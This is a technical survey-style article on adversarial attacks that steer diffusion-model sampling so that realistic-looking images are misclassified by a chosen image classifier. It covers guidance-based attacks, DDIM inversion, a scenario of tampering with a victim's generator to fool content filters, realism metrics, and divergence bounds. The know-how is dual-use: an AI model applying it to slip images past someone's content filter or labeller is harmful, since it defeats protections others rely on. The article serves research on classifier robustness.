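# Adversarial attacks on the sampling process of diffusion models, and how they keep the images realistic

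## Diffusion sampling and adversarial examples

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images. It starts from pure random noise and removes a little of it at a time, over ten to a thousand steps, until a picture remains. An adversarial example is an input that a classifier (a network that assigns labels to images) mislabels but a person would not. Around 2023, researchers began combining the two by steering the denoising steps so that the finished picture would look ordinary to a person but get the wrong label from one chosen network, the target classifier. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) lists eighteen papers that use diffusion models against image classifiers.

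Diffusion models generate an image over many steps, and an attacker can perturb the sample at each one. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes generation as a coarse-to-fine process in which structure comes before detail, and attributes both the models' slowness and the fine control users have over them to this gradual build-up.

### From image to noise and back

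Training begins with the opposite operation. The forward process takes a real image $x_0$ and mixes in Gaussian noise until nothing recognisable is left. In the version that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, made standard, there are 1,000 steps. Step $t$ shrinks the current image by a factor $\sqrt{1-\beta_t}$ and adds fresh noise of variance $\beta_t$, with $\beta_t$ rising from 0.0001 to 0.02. Sums of Gaussians are Gaussian, so nobody has to run the steps one by one. A single formula gives the state at any step:

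$$x_t = \alpha_t\, x_0 + \sqrt{h_t}\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad h_t = 1-\alpha_t^2 .$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is how much of the image remains and $h_t$ is the variance of the noise. The notation follows *Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models* (Guo, Yuan and colleagues, 2024). Other papers use different symbols, and Ho and colleagues write $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ for the $\alpha_t$ used here. With Ho and colleagues' schedule, $\alpha_t$ ends at about 0.006, so the last state is effectively noise.

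Running this backwards takes one piece of knowledge. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, wrote the forward process in continuous time as $dx = f\,dt + g\,dw$, where $f$ is a drift, $g$ sets the noise level and $w$ is Brownian motion. A theorem from 1982 then gives the reverse process:

$$dx = \left[f(x,t) - g(t)^2\, \nabla_x \log p_t(x)\right]dt + g(t)\, d\bar w ,$$

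with time running from noise to data. The designer picks $f$ and $g$. The only unknown is $\nabla_x \log p_t(x)$, the gradient of the log-density of noisy images at time $t$, and this is the score. It is a vector with as many entries as the image has, and it points to where noisy images are more probable.

The score of natural images can't be computed directly, but a network can learn to estimate it by predicting noise. During training, a known amount of noise is added to an image, and the network $\epsilon_\theta$ learns to predict that noise with a squared-error loss. Ho and Salimans (2022) state in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* that $\epsilon_\theta(x_t) \approx -\sqrt{h_t}\,\nabla \log p_t(x_t)$, so the predicted noise estimates the score up to a scale factor. They caution that the output of an unconstrained network need not be the exact gradient of any function, so the learned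 score may not be the exact score of any distribution.

The score also contains a guess at the finished picture. This clean estimate comes from Tweedie's formula:

$$\hat x_0 = \mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t] = \frac{x_t + h_t \nabla \log p_t(x_t)}{\alpha_t} .$$

The derivation starts from the density $p_t$, which is an average of Gaussians, one centred on $\alpha_t x_0$ for each possible clean image $x_0$. The gradient of $\log p_t$ is therefore the average of $-(x_t - \alpha_t x_0)/h_t$ over all clean images, each weighted by its probability given $x_t$. Solving for the weighted average of $x_0$ gives the formula.

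The clean estimate is an average of possible images, and such an average usually doesn't look like a real image. This matters a good deal when the estimate is given to a classifier. Suppose there are only two images, the numbers $-1$ and $+1$, and they are equally common. The clean estimate is then $\tanh(\alpha_t x_t/h_t)$. At a noisy step with $\alpha_t = 0.6$, the state $x_t = 0.1$ gives an estimate of 0.09, which is far from both images. Near the end of sampling, with $\alpha_t = 0.98$, the same state gives 0.99, which is almost $+1$. With real images, the early estimate is blurry for the same reason, and it sharpens as the noise falls.

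### Random and deterministic samplers

The sampler of Ho and colleagues, known as DDPM after the title of their paper, turns the reverse process into a loop. Writing $s_\theta$ for the learned score, each step computes

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\bigl(x_t + \beta_t\, s_\theta(x_t,t)\bigr) + \sigma_t z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,I).$$

At each step, the model moves the state along the score and then adds a little new noise. The sequence of states from $x_T$ to $x_0$ is the sampling trajectory. Because of the added noise, two runs from the same $x_T$ can produce quite different images.

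Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, noticed that the training loss depends only on how noisy each state is and is indifferent to the path between states. So one trained network can serve a whole family of samplers. Theirs, DDIM, computes the clean estimate at each step and then puts the right amount of noise back:

$$x_{t-1} = \alpha_{t-1}\,\hat x_0 + \sqrt{h_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) + \sigma_t z .$$

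One setting of $\sigma_t$ recovers DDPM. Setting $\sigma_t = 0$ makes sampling deterministic, which is what people usually mean by DDIM. The starting noise alone then determines the finished image, which *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) considers a key advantage of the method. DDIM is also faster, reaching the quality of a 1,000-step run in 20 to 100 steps.

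Deterministic sampling makes the generator an ordinary differentiable function from noise to image, which an attacker can also roughly reverse. DDIM inversion runs the update backward, from a real photograph to the starting noise that would have produced it. The reversal is inexact because each backward step needs the network's prediction at a state it has not reached yet, and uses the prediction at the current state instead. Taking more steps reduces the error. The DDIM paper reports the error from encoding and then decoding test images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the mean squared error was 0.014 with 10 steps, 0.0009 with 100 and 0.0001 with 1,000. Inversion lets an attacker start from a real photograph, find its noise, alter that noise or a later state, and denoise again.

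Most large image generators run the diffusion process on compressed images instead of pixels. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) used this approach to reduce computation, because drawing 50,000 samples from a strong pixel-space model took about five days on one high-end graphics processor. They first trained an autoencoder, whose encoder compresses an image to a small grid of numbers (the latent) and whose decoder turns the grid back into an image. The diffusion model works only on latents, and the decoder produces the picture in a single pass at the end. With a compression factor of 8, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a 64 by 64 grid. They trained the autoencoder partly to keep its output locally realistic, which gives a latent-space attack some help in keeping textures realistic without extra work.

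The compression loses some information. *SDXL* (2023), which describes a later version of Stable Diffusion, reports a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 24.7 decibels for its improved autoencoder on test photographs. This means a typical error of around 15 brightness levels out of 255, even without an attack.

### Steering the sampler

Guidance is an extra term in the sampling steps that pulls the output toward a goal. Generating images of class $y$ requires the score of noisy images given $y$, which Bayes' rule splits into two terms: $\nabla \log p_t(x_t \mid y) = \nabla \log p_t(x_t) + \nabla \log p_t(y \mid x_t)$. The diffusion model supplies the first term, and a classifier can supply the second.

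Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, did exactly this. They trained a classifier $p_\phi$ on noisy images and, at each step, moved the mean $\mu$ of the sampler's Gaussian toward the wanted class:

$$x_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(\mu + s\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t} \log p_\phi(y \mid x_t),\; \Sigma\bigr),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the variance of the step and $s$ the guidance strength. The formula is an approximation. It treats the classifier's log-probability as a straight slope over the width of one step, which is reasonable when the steps are many and small and the classifier is smooth.

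Replacing $y$ with a wrong label turns classifier guidance into adversarial guidance without changing the arithmetic. Ho and Salimans wrote that classifier guidance can be read as a gradient-based adversarial attack even when the label is correct, and they wondered whether it scores well on quality metrics because it fools the networks that compute them. Dhariwal and Nichol reported that they could raise the guidance strength tenfold without getting adversarial examples. The two positions are compatible, because Dhariwal and Nichol's conditions were much more favorable than an attacker's. Their classifier had been trained on noisy images and was guiding each image toward the class it was meant to show.

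Ho and Salimans proposed to drop the classifier. Their classifier-free guidance trains one network to predict noise both with a condition $c$ (a class label or, in text-to-image systems, a caption) and without it, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t).$$

Classifier-free guidance uses no classifier gradient, so it cannot be called an attack on a classifier. It is still useful to attackers because it makes the image match its intended content, and they can separately push the image toward the wrong label.

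### Adversarial examples, with and without a limit

Adversarial examples are older than diffusion models. In the classic form the attacker takes a correctly classified image $x$ with label $y$ and looks for a small change that raises the classifier's loss $L$. "Small" has an exact meaning: the size of the change, under some norm, may not exceed a limit $\epsilon$. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It repeats

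$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_\epsilon\!\left[x^{(k)} + a\,\operatorname{sign} \nabla_x L\bigl(f(x^{(k)}), y\bigr)\right],$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $a$ is a step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ puts the result back inside the limit by clipping any pixel that has moved too far. (Despite the name, the method climbs.) A common limit is 8/255 in the maximum norm, which allows each colour value of each pixel to move by at most 8 levels out of 255.

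The limit lets attackers avoid asking a human judge whether a picture still shows what it showed before, because people presume that it does if no pixel has changed by more than 8 levels. The limit also rules out many changes. Even encoding and decoding a photograph with a latent diffusion model's autoencoder, without any attack, typically changes it by more than the limit allows.

In 2018 Yang Song, later the first author of the score-based framework above, and his co-workers dropped the limit. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a short vector of random numbers $z$ into an image in one pass, and searched over $z$ for images that a classifier got wrong. Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, write the resulting set as

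$$A = \{\,x \in \mathcal{G}(z_{\text{adv}}, y) \;:\; f(x) \neq y\,\},$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ is a generator asked for class $y$. These are unrestricted adversarial examples. There is no original to compare them with, and hence no distance to bound.

The formula also assumes that the generator's picture shows a $y$, which is not guaranteed. If a GAN is asked for a mushroom and $z$ is changed until the classifier reports a dog, the result may be a picture of a dog, which the classifier has labelled correctly. Dai and colleagues call such images flipped-label examples. They attribute them to the GAN, because its $z$ has few dimensions, small changes to $z$ have large effects, and the generator was not trained on gradient-shifted inputs. Their method, AdvDiff, instead adds the target classifier's gradient in many small increments during diffusion sampling.

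Their last criticism of GANs also applies to diffusion models, which aren't trained on noisy photographs with a classifier's gradient added either. But unlike a GAN, a diffusion model takes more steps after the gradient is added, and the score can act on the perturbed sample during those steps. Whether they repair the image, undo the attack or do neither depends on the direction of the perturbation.

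### Who the attacker is

In nearly all of this literature, the attacker runs the generator. They download a trained diffusion model, run it on their own machine with a modified sampling loop, and submit the finished images to somebody else's classifier. They need the generator's weights and the freedom to change its sampling code, both of which come with any openly released model, but they don't need to retrain the generator.

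Access to the classifier is harder to get. The methods above use $\nabla \log p_f(y \mid x)$, the gradient of the target classifier's output, and computing it requires the classifier's weights. This is the white-box setting. An attacker without the weights can attack a substitute classifier and hope that the images also fool the target, which is called transferability, or can query the target and use its answers to guide the attack. In every setting, attackers who run the generator can make many images and discard the ones that fail.

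A different attacker tampers with a generator that the victim runs. The victim requests a picture, receives one that looks right, and passes it to a classifier, such as a content filter or an automatic labeller, which misclassifies it. This attacker needs write access to part of the victim's system, such as the sampling code or the weights. With a deterministic sampler, control over the starting noise may be enough, since the noise determines the picture. The attacker also needs knowledge of the classifier, or a substitute classifier. The picture must meet a stricter standard of realism, because the victim asked for something specific and is looking at the result.

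There is little evidence on this scenario, in which an attacker tampers with someone else's generator. Alotaibi and Ahmed sort their eighteen papers on image classifiers into four groups by what the diffusion model does in the attack, and the generator is not the victim in any group. The field's reported numbers therefore come from attackers using their own generators. They apply to a tampered generator only to the extent that the attacker can do the same computation inside someone else's system, for a request the attacker did not choose.

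### Success, realism and the trade between them

Attack success rate is the share of attacked images that the target classifier mislabels or, in a targeted attack, the share that receive the attacker's chosen wrong label. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. It extracts features from both sets with the image-recognition network Inception-V3, fits a Gaussian to each set of features and measures the distance between the two Gaussians, so a lower score means the two sets are more similar. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares two individual images by the distance between their features in a trained network, weighted to agree with human judgements of similarity. LPIPS needs an original image, so it suits attacks that start from an inverted photograph, while FID suits images generated from scratch. Neither metric involves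 a person looking at the attacked images, and Dhariwal and Nichol warned that metrics such as FID are an imperfect proxy for human judgement.

The central difficulty is that making an attack more successful tends to make its images less realistic. The score moves each state toward natural-looking images, while the attacker's gradient moves it toward images that the classifier gets wrong, whether or not they look realistic. If the gradient is too weak, the classifier labels the image correctly. Strengthening it raises the success rate, but the departures from the normal trajectory accumulate from step to step. In *DPAC*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured this for AdvDiff on a hundred classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The FID worsened from 34.66 at AdvDiff's best setting to 69.37 at high guidance strength, where the images had visible artefacts. A smeared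 image is a poor adversarial example because a person might misclassify it too.

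## What "realistic" can mean, and how much an attack must change

Papers in this field call their attacked images natural, realistic, on-manifold or true to the data distribution, often interchangeably. These terms cover four different properties. An image can have one without another, and no successful attack can produce an image with all four.

### Four properties

Let $P$ be the distribution of pairs $(x, y)$ that the unsteered generator produces, where $y$ is the class somebody asked for and $x$ is the picture. Let $Q$ be the distribution of pairs under attack. The properties are:

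- Each image lies on the data manifold.
- The outputs as a whole keep their distribution, so that $Q = P$.
- A person still sees the intended class $y$ in the picture.
- The image still resembles a given original, by some distance such as LPIPS.

Lying on the manifold is a property of a single image, and it is hard to define. The score points toward higher probability, but a more probable image does not necessarily look more natural. Theis (2024) shows this with coin tosses in *What makes an image realistic?* If a coin lands heads slightly more than half the time, the most probable sequence of a thousand tosses is a thousand heads, yet anyone who saw it would suspect a fault. Requiring a typical probability instead of a high one doesn't solve the problem. With a fair coin, every sequence is equally probable, so the test accepts all of them. With Gaussian noise, the test constrains little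 more than the length of the vector, so an optimiser could satisfy it by adjusting an image's contrast.

Theis proposes a different measure, the randomness deficiency:

$$U(x) = -\log_2 P(x) - K(x),$$

where $P$ is here a distribution over images alone and $K(x)$ is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs $x$. The first term is the number of bits needed to encode $x$ with a code designed for $P$. If a much shorter program exists, $x$ has a pattern that $P$ doesn't explain. A thousand heads from a fair coin take 1,000 bits under $P$, but a very short program prints them. No algorithm can compute $K$, so the measure serves as a standard for judging practical tests. It also makes realism relative to a chosen distribution: a scanned handwritten digit is realistic among digits and unrealistic among photographs. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, likewise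 tie realism to the source of the images instead of to photographic quality, because many ImageNet photographs are themselves old and badly lit.

Keeping the distribution is a property of the whole set. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, describe it through a guessing game. An observer sees one image, equally likely to come from either of two sets, and guesses which. The best possible observer is right with probability

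$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\, d_{\mathrm{TV}},$$

where $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$, the total variation distance, is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. If the distributions are equal, the observer can do no better than toss a coin.

Diffusion models fail this test against real photographs even without an attack. *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (2024) reports that trained networks separate generated images from real ones with high accuracy, although the generators have low FID scores. A fair test therefore compares an attack's images with the generator's own unsteered output, as the definition of $P$ above does.

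Resemblance needs an original and a notion of distance, and the distance need not count pixels. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, write an attack as sampling from a product of two distributions:

$$p_{\mathrm{adv}}(x) \;\propto\; p_{\mathrm{vic}}(x \mid y_{\mathrm{tar}})\; p_{\mathrm{dis}}(x \mid x_{\mathrm{ori}}).$$

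The factor $p_{\mathrm{vic}}$ is large where the target classifier outputs the attacker's label $y_{\mathrm{tar}}$, and $p_{\mathrm{dis}}$ is large near the original image $x_{\mathrm{ori}}$. The usual squared-distance penalty corresponds to a Gaussian $p_{\mathrm{dis}}$ centred on the original. Zhang and colleagues replace the Gaussian with a generative model. In one version, they train it on scaled, rotated and distorted copies of a handwritten digit, so a rotated 7 counts as close to the original 7 even though many pixels differ.

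### Cases that pull the properties apart

A flipped-label image can be a flawless photograph on the manifold and still not show the requested class, such as a dog produced for a mushroom request. Automatic scores can miss this completely. The success rate counts the dog as a success because the label isn't "mushroom". FID pools all the images before comparing them, so it can be good even when a realistic photograph shows the wrong class.

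In the extreme case, steering could turn each of a hundred classes into the next one in a list, and the last into the first. The pooled images would be the same as before, so FID would not change, and the reported success rate would equal the classifier's accuracy. Published evaluations can come close to this. Lee and colleagues used the first hundred ImageNet classes, set the target for each to the next class in the list, and computed FID on the pooled images. Readers could not tell from the success rate and FID alone whether any of the images had come to show the target class instead of the original one.

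Dai and colleagues look for flipped labels using recall, roughly the share of real images that fall close to some generated one. A GAN attack raised recall from 0.21 to 0.35, while AdvDiff raised it only from 0.73 to 0.75. That fits their claim that GAN attacks flip labels more, but recall also rises when a generator becomes more varied. Labels can also flip partially. When Zhang and colleagues steered handwritten digits toward the label "1" under a squared-distance penalty, the results showed traces of both digits.

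A faithful copy with faint noise resembles its original and usually keeps its class, but it lies off the manifold. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, measured how far off it lies. They built their own dataset, so they knew its manifold. It contained the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. They attacked test images with ordinary bounded noise, then searched for the nearest point on the manifold, which was almost always the original image. The noise had therefore moved the images nearly at right angles to the manifold, by a distance about equal to the size of the noise. At small noise limits a person sees no difference, so an image can be off the manifold and still look natural.

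Keeping the noise faint doesn't guarantee that an image still fits its label either. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked CIFAR-10 images within the common limit of 8/255. From a small study with people, they estimate that about 10% of the attacked images no longer fit their original label. They made the noise by attacking their most robust network, and they cite earlier findings that such noise misleads people more than noise made against ordinary networks. The figure is probably lower for attacks on a typical classifier and for larger images.

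An attack with a diffusion model can also produce faint noise. Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, compared AdvDiff's images with those the same generator makes without adversarial guidance, and found differences so small that they amount to a bounded perturbation. Dai and colleagues also report small differences, with an LPIPS distance of 0.03 and a structural similarity score of 0.96, where 1 means identical. "Unrestricted" describes what the attacker is allowed to do, so the images may still differ very little from unattacked ones.

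It is easy to make a plausible image that doesn't resemble its source. Blau and Michaeli imagine a photo-restoration program that ignores the damaged photograph and returns a random natural image, so its outputs have exactly the distribution of natural images. For an attacker, an unrelated image is a failure only if it has to pass for a known photograph.

Real photographs can also fool classifiers without an attack. Collins and colleagues call these natural adversarial samples and give the example of a shark lying on sand, which a classifier may miss if it has learned to recognise sharks by the sea around them. Such photographs are on the manifold by definition and show their true class. Stutz and colleagues searched the latent codes of generators, each trained on a single class, to find errors of this kind, and concluded that they are ordinary generalisation errors.

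As a set, however, misclassified photographs do not look like a random sample of photographs. *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal, 2022) measured FID against the ImageNet test set. ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 real photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, scored 56.6, while ImageNet's own training images scored 2.3. Some of that gap must come from how the collectors chose the photographs. Even so, 56.6 would be a poor score for a generator, and every picture in ImageNet-A is real. A bad FID can mean that individual images are defective or that good images appear in unusual proportions.

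### Why success requires a changed distribution

Let $E$ be the set of pairs $(x, y)$ that the classifier $f$ gets wrong, meaning $f(x) \neq y$. The classifier's error rate is $p = P(E)$ on unsteered samples and $q = Q(E)$ under attack. If $Q = P$, then $q = p$.

An attack that exactly preserves the distribution succeeds exactly as often as the classifier fails without the attack. Any higher success rate means that the distribution has changed. The images can still be on the manifold, because it already contains images that the classifier gets wrong. An attacker could produce only those, each still showing its intended class.

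The argument requires the distribution of pairs to stay the same. If only the pooled pictures keep their distribution, the attacker can reassign them among the requested classes, as in the ring example, and the gain in success comes from flipped labels.

Several papers claim more than this allows. Dai and colleagues describe their adversarial examples as samples from $p(x \mid y, f(x) \neq y)$, then write that these follow the data distribution $p(x \mid y)$ and that generating them does not modify it. Conditioning on an error does modify the distribution, although every such image is still possible under $p(x \mid y)$. Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao (2025), in *VENOM*, likewise say that their adversarial examples come from the same distribution as natural images, and report a success rate near 100%. Lee and colleagues put "distribution-preserving" in their title, but stronger guidance raises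 their method's success rate from 50% to 100%, so the distribution must be changing. Over the same range, FID falls from 35.7 to 33.9.

FID can stay steady while the distribution changes a lot, because it compares only the means and covariances of one network's features. In the guessing game, with $p = 0.01$ and $q = 0.98$, the total variation distance is at least 0.97, so the best observer tells attacked images from unsteered ones at least 98.5% of the time. An observer can reach 98.5% by running the target classifier and answering "attacked" whenever its label differs from the requested class, though a person looking at the same images might notice nothing.

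### The smallest change that is enough

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far $Q$ has moved from $P$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = \mathbb{E}_{Q}\!\left[\ln \frac{Q(x,y)}{P(x,y)}\right].$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A lower limit follows from the data-processing inequality, which states that applying the same function to samples from two distributions can never increase the divergence between them. Take the function that returns 1 if the classifier is wrong and 0 if it is right. It turns $P$ into a coin with bias $p$ and $Q$ into a coin with bias $q$, so

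$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) \;\ge\; q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

For $p = 0.01$ and $q = 0.98$, the right-hand side is $0.98 \ln 98 + 0.02 \ln(0.02/0.99)$, or about 4.4 nats, regardless of the number of pixels. The finished image is a function of the sampling trajectory, so by the same inequality, the path-KL of a sampling attack must be at least this large.

An attack could in principle reach this limit exactly by making every misclassified pair 98 times as common as before and every correctly classified pair about one-fiftieth as common, without changing the proportions within each group. If the attacker wants $q = 1$, the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from $P$ is $P$ conditioned on an error. That divergence is $-\ln p$, or about 4.6 nats at $p = 0.01$. Dai and colleagues set out to sample from this conditional distribution.

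Guidance pushes samples in some direction, which can change the distribution of images more than necessary. As a simple model, suppose the classifier's mistakes depend on a single feature of the image that follows a standard normal distribution, and it errs whenever the feature exceeds 2.33, which happens 1% of the time. The attacker adds the same amount $m$ to the feature in every image. For 98% of images to exceed the threshold, $m$ must be $2.33 + 2.05 = 4.38$. The divergence between two normal distributions with unit variance and means $m$ apart is $m^2/2$, which here is 9.6 nats, more than twice the minimum.

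Shifting the images makes a larger change than conditioning on an error because it overshoots. Images conditioned on an error average 2.67, just past the threshold. The shifted images average 4.38, a value that only about six in a million unsteered images exceed. They are much more extreme than they need to be to fool the classifier, and in a real picture an extreme feature may be visible. The toy model leaves out the sampler's later steps, which respond to the push, but it shows that two attacks with equal success rates can differ widely in how much they change.

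### Attacking without steering

An attacker can sample the conditional distribution exactly, without changing the sampler, by rejection sampling: they draw ordinary images, run the classifier and keep the ones it misclassifies. This takes $1/p$ draws per success on average, or 100 at $p = 0.01$. The divergence of the kept images from ordinary ones is the natural logarithm of that average, or about 4.6 nats at $p = 0.01$. An attacker who wants a 98% chance of at least one success needs about 390 draws.

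For comparison, Dai and colleagues report 9.2 seconds per AdvDiff image on ImageNet, with up to five passes through the sampler. At that speed, a hundred passes take about three minutes, and unsteered passes should be quicker because they need no classifier gradient. Rejection also requires access only to the classifier's predictions, not its weights.

The computation it needs depends on $p$, and measured values of $p$ vary widely. Wiles and colleagues asked Imagen, a text-to-image model from Google, for realistic photographs of a class, and ran the results through ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier. They counted only serious errors, which they identified by comparing the classifier's top three labels with the family of the true label. With a plain prompt, the error rate was 0.11% for Persian cats and 0.93% for crayfish. On real ImageNet test photographs of the same classes, the rates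 were 16% and 18%. They suggest the generated images had lower error rates because the generator draws more conventional pictures.

Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues report a much higher figure for a different generator and a looser criterion. They made images with Stable Diffusion, using ImageNet class names as prompts and no attack. A ResNet-50 labelled 40% of them correctly. Many of the names are ambiguous ("drake", "black widow"), so they discarded every label whose test image the classifier got wrong, which left 466 of 1,000. On those labels, the classifier was right 72% of the time.

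The bound and the expected number of draws follow from these rates:

| Images requested | Error counted | Ordinary rate $p$ | Minimum change for 98% success | Draws per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, all labels | any | 60% | 0.4 nats | 1.7 |
| Stable Diffusion, 466 clearer labels | any | 28% | 1.2 nats | 3.6 |
| Imagen, crayfish | any serious error | 0.93% | 4.5 nats | 108 |
| Imagen, Persian cat | any serious error | 0.11% | 6.6 nats | 910 |
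| Imagen, crayfish in a net | "chainlink fence" | 1.73% | 3.9 nats | 58 |
| Imagen, crayfish | "chainlink fence" | 0.00047% | 11.9 nats | 213,000 |
| Imagen, Persian cat | "snow leopard" | 0.00022% | 12.7 nats | 455,000 |

When the unsteered error rate $p$ is 28%, an attack's untargeted success rate means little unless $p$ is reported too. Five unsteered draws would contain at least one error up to 81% of the time, and somewhat less often if the errors cluster in a few classes. An attack that reports its best result from several tries should be compared with the rate for the same number of unsteered draws.

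Rejection needs far more samples when the attacker wants a specific wrong label. Wiles and colleagues had to generate 9.1 million images of Persian cats to collect 20 that the classifier called snow leopards. Steering has a clear advantage for such targeted attacks.

A better caption can make much of the required change. Wiles and colleagues used a captioning model to describe the failures they found, then fed the descriptions back to the generator. Adding "it is in a net" to the request for a crayfish made the "chainlink fence" error about 3,700 times as frequent. The kept images are still at least 12.3 nats from the distribution of plain crayfish pictures, since the bound applies whatever method the attacker uses, but the caption covers most of that distance before the attacker has to discard any images.

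Errors found this way also carry over to other classifiers. Wiles and colleagues used captions of ImageNet-A photographs as prompts to build a set of 12,332 images that their ResNet-50 got wrong. A ResNet trained from a different random seed failed on 78% of them, and larger models with more training data failed on 39% to 53%. AdvDiff's targeted images, made against a ResNet-50, fooled the deeper ResNet-152 only 20.5% of the time. The two experiments used different images and different criteria for failure, so the gap is only suggestive, but it fits the explanation Collins and colleagues cite for natural errors, that separately trained classifiers learn to rely on the same misleading cues.

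Rejection sampling also limits how often flaws can appear in the images it keeps. *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* (2025) develops Theis's measure for data compression and requires each single output to satisfy every computable test of realism. A scheme that picks its outputs from a list of random draws from the source meets this requirement with high probability, because every item on the list came from the source. Images kept by rejection also came from the source, but selection can make flaws more common. If a share $p$ of images is kept, a flaw that occurs in a share $r$ of unsteered images can occur in at most $r/p$ of the kept ones. At $p = 0.01$, an artefact found in one unsteered image in 10,000 can appear in at most one kept image in 100.

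The same factor of 100 does not protect against more common flaws such as flipped labels. Wiles and colleagues found that their generator drew the wrong object 1.45% of the time when the prompt was unambiguous. If the classifier labels those images correctly and mislabels 1% of the images that do match the prompt, about six in ten of the kept images will be flipped labels. The attacker still has to check the kept images, or have someone else check them, before counting them as successes.

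## How the sampler corrects a push off the manifold and keeps one along it

When an attack pushes an intermediate state, the remaining denoising steps can shrink, keep or enlarge the push. The outcome depends mostly on the direction of the push relative to the data manifold and on how much noise is left. Nobody can calculate the effect exactly for real images, but a little algebra gives it for data on a straight line.

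### A line in the plane

Suppose an image has only two pixels and every natural image has the form $(U, 0)$, where $U$ is a standard normal number. The data manifold is the horizontal axis. The forward process gives $x = \alpha x_0 + \sqrt{h}\,\varepsilon$ with $\alpha^2 + h = 1$. The first coordinate, $\alpha U + \sqrt{h}\,\varepsilon_1$, has variance $\alpha^2 + h = 1$ at every noise level. The second is pure noise with variance $h$. The log-density is therefore $-x_1^2/2 - x_2^2/(2h)$ plus a constant, and its gradient is the score:

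$$\nabla \log p(x) = \left(-x_1,\; -\frac{x_2}{h}\right).$$

Tweedie's formula turns the score into the clean estimate:

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x + h\,\nabla \log p(x)}{\alpha} = \left(\frac{(1-h)\,x_1}{\alpha},\; 0\right) = (\alpha x_1,\; 0).$$

The clean estimate always lies on the line, however far off it the current state is.

The deterministic sampler, DDIM, moves from noise level $h$ to a lower level $h'$ by shrinking the clean estimate by $\alpha'$ and adding back the predicted noise at its new strength. The predicted noise is $-\sqrt{h}$ times the score, or $(\sqrt{h}\,x_1,\; x_2/\sqrt{h})$. The new state is

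$$x_1' = \bigl(\alpha\alpha' + \sqrt{hh'}\bigr)\,x_1, \qquad x_2' = \sqrt{\frac{h'}{h}}\;x_2 .$$

An offset from the line shrinks by $\sqrt{h'/h}$, whether the sampler covers the distance in one step or a thousand. Between $h = 0.25$ and $h = 0.01$, it falls to a fifth. The sampler removes the push only because it shrinks everything at right angles to the line. The typical size of the noise falls by the same factor, so a push that starts three times as large as the noise stays three times as large as the noise.

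Each step instead multiplies an offset along the line by $\alpha\alpha' + \sqrt{hh'}$. When the two noise levels are close, this factor is the cosine of a small angle, so it is close to 1. A single jump from $h = 0.25$ to $h = 0.01$ keeps 91% of the offset, and ten steps of equal angle over the same range keep 99%. As the steps get smaller and more numerous, the fraction kept approaches 100%.

Random sampling corrects a push more strongly in both directions. In the small-step limit of the DDPM sampler, an offset away from the line shrinks by a factor of $(\alpha/\alpha')(h'/h)$, and an offset along it shrinks by a factor of $\alpha/\alpha'$. The table compares two runs that use the same random noise and differ only by a single push. It shows how much of the push is left at $h = 0.0001$, the least noisy state in the schedule of Ho and colleagues.

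| Noise variance $h$ at the push | Off the line, deterministic | Off the line, random | Along the line, deterministic | Along the line, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 0.004% | 100% | 32% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 0.03% | 100% | 87% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 1% | 100% | 99.5% |
| 0.001 | 32% | 10% | 100% | 100% |

The sampler mostly erases early pushes off the line, but late ones survive. Purification, the defence that adds noise to an image and then denoises it, relies on the same decay. The last step is an exception in many samplers, because they end by returning the clean estimate itself. In this example that estimate is exactly on the line, so with a perfect score only a push added after that step would remain. A learned network is less thorough, because at such low noise it has been trained to remove very faint specks and is likely to treat a stronger pattern as part of the picture.

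The difference between "along" and "off" is one of degree. If the data have variance $s^2$ in some direction, the deterministic sampler multiplies an offset in that direction by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha'^2 s^2 + h'}{\alpha^2 s^2 + h}} .$$

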